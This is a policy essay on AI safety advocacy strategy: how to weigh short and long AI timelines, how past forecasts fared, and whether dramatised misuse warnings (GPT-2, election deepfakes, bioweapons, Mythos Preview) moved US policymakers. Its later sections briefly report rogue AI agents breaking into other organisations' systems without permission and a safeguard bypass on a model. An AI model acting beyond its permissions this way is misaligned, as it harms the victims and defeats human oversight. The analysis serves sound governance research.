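In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company probably reaches automation first, capabilities then rise very fast, and governments have barely begun to use AI. People worried about the risks have plenty of money from investments in AI companies but no time to spend most of it well. By 2035, today's leading companies may have fallen behind, China may make its own advanced chips, and society will have had a decade to get used to AI at the current level or better. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally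 likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

Longer timelines give advocates more resources. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds a good deal of AI safety work, at 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, the community would be between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. People would also understand the problem better. Researchers have analysed some plausible dangers, including AI-assisted coups, publicly and in depth only in the last few years.

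It is less clear whether advocates' influence will grow over time. Junior staff become senior, and a candidate for state office whom advocates support today might be in the Senate by 2035. But safety researchers have close ties to the leading companies, and Forethought expects those ties to matter less if a government takes over AI development or if China leads it. An advocate who thinks the current US administration is unusually hard to persuade has a separate reason to value the years after its term ends in January 2029.

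The benefit of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in its probability multiplied by how good the future would otherwise be. The note's most original point is that the second factor may also depend on when AI arrives. Two researchers separately estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values among those in charge, and failures to reflect or cooperate well, then multiplied them to get a rough value for the future. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their values differed by a factor of four or five, but both rated the 2035 future higher, by roughly 30% and 50%.

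In the earlier example, that would noticeably reduce the advantage of early work but not reverse it. The advantage would fall from threefold to between 2 and 2.3 times, and the early world's weight would fall from 56% to between 46% and 50%.

The result is also fragile. The researchers write that they could have ranked the 2027 future first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. Much of the result comes from their belief that extreme concentration of power is more likely after a very fast transition, and that authoritarian governments will control more of the future if AI comes late. Someone less worried about China would value the late world more.

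Forethought concludes that people with the right knowledge and contacts who can start work today should probably focus on preventing a takeover on shorter timelines. Funders should probably focus on dates closer to 2035. It tentatively suggests that people who want to improve the future in other ways focus on dates closer to 2045. Most policy advocates belong to the first group if what they ask for can happen quickly.

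### Planning for the whole spread

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the argument between short and long timelines is mostly a mistake. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He is forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, so his dates should be somewhat later than dates for powerful AI.

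Even people known for short timelines spread their forecasts over many years. When Ord wrote, earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ended after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.

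To weight those figures by leverage, suppose that work is three times as effective if AI arrives in the current term as it would be for later dates, and twice as effective if AI arrives in the next term. The current term then gets 44% of the total weight, the next term 37%, and later dates 19%. On these assumptions, an advocate who planned only for 2028 would ignore more than half of the total weight.

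Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to resolve, which he thinks is unlikely to happen before the events do. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he suspects people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against an early arrival and may be betting on one.

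He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on his 20%. Lifland and colleagues give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If they are right, a five-year project that would become worthless once such AI arrived would keep less than 65% of its expected value at best, and perhaps less than 35%. It could still be worth doing if the alternative were poor. Broad timelines are a reason to discount slow projects by the right amount instead of rejecting them outright,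 but not to favour them.

### Should advocates take bigger gambles?

Some people in AI governance argue that short timelines favour high-variance strategies, which may do very well or fail badly. A funder who expects powerful AI in 15 years can wait for excellent founders before setting up an organisation, but one who expects it in five may do better with decent founders today. Suppose the decent founders would achieve 60 units of good, and the excellent ones, available in two years, would achieve 100, or nothing if powerful AI arrived first. Waiting is then worth it only if the chance of arrival within two years is below 40%.

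The same people tend to be sceptical of national legislation because it is slow. Advocates have to raise awareness and shift public opinion before politicians take notice, and passing and enforcing a law then takes more time. They think that if powerful AI arrives before 2030, persuading a few leading companies to act more safely will achieve more than campaigning for national laws. Little that Congress has done so far contradicts them, although the export controls on Anthropic's models showed how quickly a government can act with powers it already has.

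Critics object that such plans look good only to people who are overconfident about the date. If early arrival has a 30% chance, a plan that gains 50 if arrival is early and loses 30 if it is late has an expected payoff of −6. The critics think a movement, at least, should hedge.

The proponents partly agree. They think large funders should plan for the full range of dates, for example by supporting AI safety work in China, which may matter only on longer timelines. But an individual or a small organisation can't plan well for every date, so it should choose a year and try to have solved its part of the problem by then. The proponents also think funders are still too cautious, because waiting a couple of years for better founders, though sensible in most fields, may be a serious error in this one.

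That answer works for gambles whose losses fall on the gambler. If a foundation backs a mediocre organisation, it loses some money and can stop. A public campaign that turns a legislature against AI safety bills also hurts groups that had no say in the campaign. Advocates should want much better odds before taking this kind of gamble, even if they are sure that time is short.

### Different jobs, different timelines

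People who share a forecast can rightly plan for different dates, because *k* depends on what each can do and when. For example, three people who all give the early world a 30% chance may each have a different *k*.

An employee of a leading AI company can change its testing or security rules this year. If she is five times as useful in the early world as in the late one, she should give the early world about 68% of her attention, assuming that effort should be proportional to the weights. An official who can work on both this year's testing agreements and a permanent agency might be equally useful in either world, which makes the figure 30%. A first-year student who would be only a fifth as useful in the early world should give it about 8%, so she can finish her degree without believing that powerful AI is far away.

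It would be a mistake, then, to infer people's forecasts from their careers, or for everyone to copy the company employee because her work sounds the most urgent.

To divide the work, advocates need some knowledge of what others are doing. If every advocate notices that the early world is neglected and shifts their effort there, it stops being neglected and *k* falls. Nobody seems to have good figures on how the field divides its effort. Ord says he isn't sure whether the field is overcommitted to short timelines, because the full portfolio is hard to see.

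Reputation is harder to divide than labour. Suppose that one group campaigns on the claim that powerful AI will arrive in 2027, while another builds slow support for a permanent testing agency. On paper the movement has hedged. But if 2027 passes quietly and officials think of both groups as "the AI safety people", the second group may lose its audience just when its own forecast has proved correct. Ord worries about this, and especially about a single named year, since most people take it as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened. (Whether missed forecasts really do that much damage is a separate empirical question.)

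A mistaken prediction is more likely when groups decide independently. Suppose ten groups each consider making the same dramatic prediction, which would be a mistake, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. A group should therefore consult the others before risking their shared reputation, and groups with different priorities can at least quote the same range of dates.

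### How have the forecasts done?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

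| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of METR's tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
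| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's figures for the two tests were above average when he made them. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like those in the last row by December 2027. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, since he predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

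*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, was among the most aggressive forecasts and has turned out to be among the most accurate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that real progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. They helped write the scenario, so they aren't neutral judges, but Todd relies on the same estimate.

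However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now.

As of early December 2026, AI has several capabilities that people expected in 2026 or 2027. It can solve major open problems in mathematics, complete programming tasks that take people hours, and forecast about as well as leading human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual system.

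AI is also speeding up its own development. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with the pace of progress only about doubling, unless they were exaggerating or something else was holding the research back.

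AI that does this research without people doesn't exist yet. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic. It also reported that co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. No known system can do all white-collar work or meet the full definition of powerful AI that Anthropic gave the White House. Anthropic's predicted window for such a system runs into early 2027, so the forecast hasn't failed, but very little of that window is left.

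Naam provides the best evidence that the tests exaggerate. He calculates that on real work inside the companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long as Naam's.

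Forecasters have also changed their minds a lot. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* recounts January 2026 press reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had delayed their forecasts for fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% interval stretching to 2070. METR's report then surprised them all. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, there had been less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think it is.

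An advocate who rebuilt their strategy after each of these updates would have changed direction several times in a year and finished very little. Most of the errors in Todd's list are in the same direction, which is a reason to move one's estimate earlier, but the list covers only 18 months. Forecasters who learn they were too slow may also overcorrect.

### What this changes for policy

Evidence from late 2026 makes the early world more likely, at least in terms of capability. If an advocate's probability for the early world rises from 30% to 50% and early work is still three times as effective, that world's weight rises from 56% to 75%.

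Early work is more effective for some policies than for others, and slow policies may not take effect in time. If a government starts now on a testing office that takes three years to build, the office will open too late to influence powerful AI that arrives in 2027 and does harm within a year, however much weight an early arrival deserves.

Suppose the office is worth 40 if it opens before powerful AI arrives and nothing otherwise, while a quicker measure, such as placing more outside evaluators inside AI companies, is worth 20 either way. If powerful AI has a 30% chance of arriving within three years, the office has an expected value of 28 and is the better choice. At 60%, its expected value falls to 16, and the quicker measure is better. So an advocate who now expects an early arrival should move effort towards measures that can start within months, including ones they would regret if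 AI came late.

The 2027 forecasts also assume that companies don't deliberately slow down. If Amodei's pacing proposals succeed, the date will be later and the slow policies will regain some of their value. Someone who finds Naam's evidence more persuasive than METR's has less reason to change plans, and might sensibly keep most of their effort on the testing office.

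## Does dramatising a specific misuse move policymakers?

Dramatising a misuse sometimes moves policymakers, but it leads to meetings and voluntary programmes more often than laws. The most important recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at breaking into software. Within a month, an administration that had dismissed AI safety was discussing whether to check new models before release. Officials said Mythos had alarmed them, but they had other reasons to act, and it isn't clear how much the publicity added to what Anthropic had already told them in private.

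### Why advocates want to break through

A month after his essay on timelines, Clark imagined in *Import AI 410* how warnings about AI sound to a senior policymaker. The policymaker starts the day worrying about a land war in Europe, inflation, conflict between the US and China, and seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD says that something like a god is coming in two years and that everyone will die unless the policymaker deals with it now. Clark thinks people with these views often don't realise how crazy they sound.

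Officials who take up AI face a lot of work before they can act on it. Their overworked staff have to learn about AI while still handling constituents' medical problems and jobs policy. The experts they consult disagree completely. Some think AI is mostly hype, some think it is so important that government should leave it alone, and some think it will probably kill everyone.

Every measure available to the official will also make somebody angry. Export controls cost a large industry money and add to international tension. A new institute needs people or funds that other deserving causes wanted. Companies negotiating voluntary commitments have more staff and better information than the official, and critics will accuse the official of giving in to them. A law uses up a lot of political capital, and opponents will scrutinise its results for years. If all of this succeeds, the official will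 get little credit, because few people believed in the catastrophe that was delayed and the young person with the PhD considers the measures the bare minimum.

Amodei remembers a similar difficulty. To people who looked only at what AI could do at the time, it resembled the latest consumer app.

Dramatising a specific misuse helps with the first part of this problem. Officials can easily picture criminals using AI to shut down a hospital's computers, and some of them already have the job of preventing it. But a vivid example doesn't give officials more staff or make a law easier to pass. We should therefore expect dramatic warnings to produce attention and inexpensive measures more reliably than binding rules.

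### Four kinds of warning

When Clark wrote about "loudly talking about and perhaps demonstrating" misuses, he combined several acts that give officials different kinds of evidence.

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, preferably with a date and a probability. In July 2023, for example, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Officials have to wait to check whether a forecast is right.

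*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario, a story about how events might unfold, though it was also meant as a forecast. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it, and the administration's policy didn't visibly change for almost a year afterwards. Stories are easy to remember, but a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely.

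In a staged demonstration, someone carries out part of a misuse under controlled conditions. In spring 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a box of test tubes to a briefing for White House officials on how chatbots could help people make dangerous viruses, Bloomberg later reported. A demonstration can prove that one step is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a real attacker would want to attempt the whole attack or could complete it.

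A disclosure reports that an existing system has a certain capability. It can be true even if no harm follows, so it is harder to discredit later. But companies rarely disclose a dangerous capability without also making a forecast. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and Anthropic withheld Mythos, both companies described real models and predicted what people would do with them.

The table compares four well-known warnings.

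| Warning | Claim | Evidence offered | By when | What happened | Policy that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | People could mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse | Samples of the model's writing | No date | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse in nine months | Voluntary work on publication norms |
| Election deepfakes (2024) | Fake audio and video could mislead voters on a large scale | Working tools and a few early fakes | The 2024 elections | Many fakes, but no good evidence that they decided a national election | A federal ruling on robocalls, a company accord and state laws |
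| Biological weapons (2023 onwards) | Chatbots would help many more people make weapons | Expert testing and demonstrations | About 2025 to 2026 | Mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help in a trial | Reporting rules, later revoked, and company safeguards |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | The model could find and exploit flaws in all major operating systems and browsers | Specific flaws, later supported by outside tests | Already true | Outside tests confirmed much of the claim | Voluntary government review of models with advanced cyber capabilities |

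### GPT-2 and the missing misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, but published only the smallest version. It released the others in stages, finishing with the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explains that the gaps between releases gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits of each size.

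The delay could work only while nobody else had such a model. According to CSET, the Georgetown think tank, several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he intended to publish his copy.

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although the model could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and people surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the largest model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't know about every threat, and it had had only nine months to look.

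Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a model of this class for about $20. Clark (2024) looked back in *Import AI 375* on "wild-eyed technologists" who had made some very confident claims.

The warning influenced how some AI researchers thought about publishing. OpenAI shared its experience with the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group that was developing norms for responsible publication. It is hard to find a law that resulted from the warning, perhaps because the proposed remedy was for researchers to be more careful, which required no action from legislators.

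### Election deepfakes and a $500 demonstration

The warnings about the 2024 elections had a deadline and an audience of politicians, who could easily imagine themselves as victims. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information, which AI was making easier to produce, as the most severe global risk over the next two years.

That month, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he had wanted to make regulators act. He boasted that he had spent $500 and got about $5 million worth of action. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced that its existing rules on robocalls covered AI-generated voices.

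Kramer had an obvious motive to describe the calls as public-spirited after reporters had identified him. The FCC later fined him $6 million. The agency had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the November before the calls, so the fake Biden calls probably hastened a decision that officials were already considering. It helped that they could act without a new law.

Other measures followed quickly. Twenty technology companies signed an accord on election deepfakes in February, and by the end of the year about 20 states had laws on the subject. Some didn't last long. For example, a federal judge blocked most of one California law on free-speech grounds about two weeks after the governor signed it.

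The harm was much smaller than many people had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that about half weren't meant to deceive, and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections that year. These counts could easily miss fakes sent in private messages, and some precautions may have worked. But the warning still led legislators to pass laws, because they acted before anyone knew whether it was right.

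### Biological weapons and the novice trial

The biology warnings also reached policymakers. In October 2023, about half a year after Casagrande's briefing, Biden's executive order on AI called for better screening of synthetic DNA and set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The briefing may have contributed, but officials had heard from many other experts by then, and ChatGPT had already made AI a political priority, so the timing is weak evidence of the briefing's influence.

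Much of the later evidence came from tests of knowledge. Clark reported on one, the Virology Capabilities Test, in the same newsletter as his essay on policymakers. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. However, answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

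Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks resembled parts of the process for producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

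Those percentages represent about four and five people. With so few participants finishing, the trial can't rule out a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and when the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

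The trial is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models already made novices dangerous. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, which ran until about mid-2026, and very weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because newer models know more and can guide a person through longer tasks. The trial also did not measure how much AI helps a trained biologist, who may be the greater threat.

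Most of the policy response came before this evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. That was a sensible response to an uncertain and very serious risk, but an official who had heard only the confident version of the warning might now feel misled.

### Was the Mythos warning accurate?

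The evidence for Mythos was much easier to check. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

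Developers had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described, so other experts could examine them. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that it could later prove it had known about the flaw without revealing the details now. It gave access to the model to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before similar models became common.

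The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated finding a flaw from writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), two skills that Anthropic had praised together. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months) on a combined index of about 15 benchmarks, which mostly tested exploit writing.

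The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending on the search. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools.

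Anthropic was right about an important capability but may have overstated part of the improvement. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly to Mythos on several tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos or tests that were too easy to show the difference.

### What changed in Washington?

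Anthropic was an unlikely company to persuade this administration. Vance had told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". That October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported. By April 2026, the company was in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk.

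On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks to discuss the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic had already been talking to US officials about it, so at least part of the government's reaction began with private discussions.

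Later that month, Vance called the leaders of the biggest AI companies. He was worried that models like Mythos could enable attacks on banks, hospitals and water plants in small towns whose governments couldn't cope. Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* that a White House briefing had helped to alarm him.

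Bessent called Mythos a "step function change" in capabilities, the Miami Herald reported. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, attributes his interest partly to banks' warnings that advanced models could endanger the systems they use to pay each other. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026. The banks had raised similar concerns for years, but Mythos made them more urgent.

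These officials were worried about particular systems they were already responsible for protecting. They were asked for much less than Clark's imaginary official, because they didn't have to accept that AI might end the world, or even form a view about when powerful AI would arrive.

In early May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared a possible review of new models to drug approval. He called Mythos "the first" model of its kind, according to Fortune (2026), and said his team was working on the problem almost full-time. Other officials soon played down the comparison (Axios, *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues reported that Bessent was privately complaining about how slowly the administration was responding (*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, 2026).

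The order Trump signed on 2 June was voluntary. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues that Mythos had changed the administration's overall approach very little. The leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security was similarly doubtful in May, telling Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot* (2026) that the true test would come if a company released a model despite credible government concerns.

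Something like that test came in June, and the government responded forcefully. On 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. PBS reported that Trump agreed this was a problem and that his team imposed export restrictions the same day. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other available models posed the same risks.

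This may be the clearest case of one misuse demonstration leading to government action, and the action hurt the company that had done most to raise the alarm. Just Security reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the action on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". That is partly unfair, since a competitor or partner could have reported the bypass to officials who had never heard of Mythos, but advocates who frighten a government can't control how it responds.

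### Would the administration have changed anyway?

An alternative explanation is that different people were in charge. Sacks, who favoured deregulation, had left his post in late March, and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Bessent had taken over much of his role. Tech Brew describes them as more hands-on and more concerned about security. This could explain much of the administration's response, but not why the Bank of Canada met Canadian banks about Mythos in the same week, or why the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. The model seems to have caused the alarm, while the change of staff made it easier for officials to act on it.

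Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Mythos led the administration to accelerate existing efforts on AI policy. If so, the disclosure hastened the order and probably influenced its contents, but the administration might have issued some kind of order anyway.

Voters may also have mattered, since the midterm elections were approaching and polls showed that most Americans wanted more federal regulation of AI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, notes that anger about data centres was setting the administration against its own supporters. But that anger doesn't explain why officials suddenly became interested in bank security in April.

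The effect of the capability is harder to separate from the effect of publicising it. OpenAI soon had a similar model, so officials would probably have faced the same problem within weeks or months. They might have reacted just as strongly to private briefings alone. Publicity probably helped by prompting banks, foreign regulators and journalists to ask what the government was doing. Restricting a product it could have sold widely also made Anthropic's warning more believable than a press release would have been. White House officials suspected that the company was also short of computing power, which Anthropic denied.

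The evidence is fairly strong that Mythos increased officials' concern about hacking in April 2026, but much weaker that dramatising a misuse generally moves policymakers. Mythos was an existing model with checkable results, so people arguing from a story or a forecast shouldn't expect the same reception.

### Did real incidents do more?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. The incidents drew mass attention and started debates about oversight around the world, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). A real incident has advantages over any demonstration because it has a victim who wants an explanation, and nobody can dismiss it as an artificial test.

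Incidents also changed which AI risks officials thought about. Mythos drew their attention to people using AI to attack computers, and the breaches shifted it to agents acting without permission. The AI Kill Switch Act and the companies' voluntary safety accord both followed the breaches.

The White House finalised the testing framework in August, only weeks after the incidents, but Trump's June order had already set a deadline of 1 August for it. The incidents may have made officials less willing to miss that deadline.

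By early December neither Mythos nor the incidents had produced a binding federal law on testing. Incidents seem more persuasive than demonstrations, but both meet the same opposition from the president and parts of the industry. Advocates can't plan for an incident and shouldn't hope for one, but they can have a draft law ready. Otherwise, the bills that appear in the first few days after an incident may miss the problem.

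### What do studies of briefings show?

No published experiment seems to compare legislators who saw a demonstration of AI misuse with similar legislators who didn't. Political scientists have run experiments on more ordinary briefings, with mixed results. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer randomly assigned policy research to members of a US state legislature and found that it made them more likely to co-sponsor the bills concerned. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer later worked with interest groups that lobbied randomly chosen legislators in two states. None of the four experiments they reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* found an effect.

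Random assignment makes these studies much better evidence about cause than any story about the White House, but they concern state bills on familiar subjects. A legislator who already has opinions about a local issue may learn little from another meeting, while one who knows nothing about AI could learn a lot.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by Leticia García Martínez of the British campaign group ControlAI, is one of the more detailed records of AI briefings. It describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians from late 2024 to May 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

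This shows that many legislators will listen to a warning about extinction, which readers of Clark's essay might doubt. It doesn't show how many the briefings persuaded, because politicians who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic to begin with, and ControlAI had no comparison group. Signing a statement is also politically far easier than the measures Clark described.

### How a cyber scare leads to cyber-only testing

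According to the White House text, classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" determine which models the June order covers. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could therefore fall outside the review. Loss of control and automated AI research, two of the other dangers for which Amodei wanted mandatory tests, don't affect coverage either.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a broader shift in focus from AI safety, which includes making systems act according to human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that the review could miss some models if officials define covered models too narrowly.

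The August framework kept the same focus. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it would test models' hacking abilities, even though it followed breaches by rogue agents. Such tests can measure whether a model could break into a company, but not necessarily whether it would try to without being asked. The White House hadn't published the framework by September, so it may cover more than the reports suggest.

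Policy stays this narrow partly because the people who respond first tend to stay in charge. The Treasury runs a new clearinghouse for software flaws because Bessent was concerned about banks, and the National Security Agency helps set the tests because it knows about hacking. Neither agency has much reason to add biology. Legislators also find it easier to agree on the one danger that frightened them than on a list of dangers. The election deepfake laws were narrow for similar reasons and did nothing about the fake voices that criminals use to steal money.

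A narrow policy can still be the better choice. It is easier to write, it burdens fewer companies, and officials may extend it later. CAISI already works on chemistry as well as hacking, so the government can still test for other dangers.

Suppose a broad testing law would be worth 100 units and has a 15% chance of passing, while a cyber-only law would be worth 30 and has a 60% chance. The expected values are 15 and 18, so campaigning for the cyber-only law is slightly better. If that law had a 20% chance of later being expanded into the broad one, the campaign for it would be worth 0.6 × (30 + 0.2 × 70) = 26.4. But if preventing hacking accounted for only a fifth of the broad law's benefit, and legislators considered the matter closed after passing the cyber-only law, that campaign would be worth 0.6 × 20 = 12. Advocates should then ask for the broad law, which would still be worth 15.

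The wording of a bill can improve these odds. A legislature could require hacking tests immediately and let the testing agency add tests for other dangers after publishing its evidence and taking comments. Advocates would still use the misuse that frightened people to get the law passed, but they wouldn't need a new scare for each additional test.

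## Do warnings that fail make people ignore later ones?

Failed warnings probably make people respond less to later ones, but the best evidence comes from tornado warnings and a laboratory game, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI. Weather forecasters call this desensitisation the cry-wolf effect. Clark gave it as a reason to hesitate before dramatising a misuse that might not happen.

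The argument against a loud warning has five premises:

1. The warning names a harm and says roughly when it will come.
2. The harm does not come.
3. People notice this and remember it.
4. They trust later warnings less as a result.
5. That loss outweighs whatever the warning gained.

The argument needs all five, so an advocate can accept that false alarms reduce trust and still think a particular warning is worth giving.

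### The worry in 2023

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a poll from two months later in which 70% of American voters agreed with the statement. Some people who worked on existential risk thought this success might have come too early.

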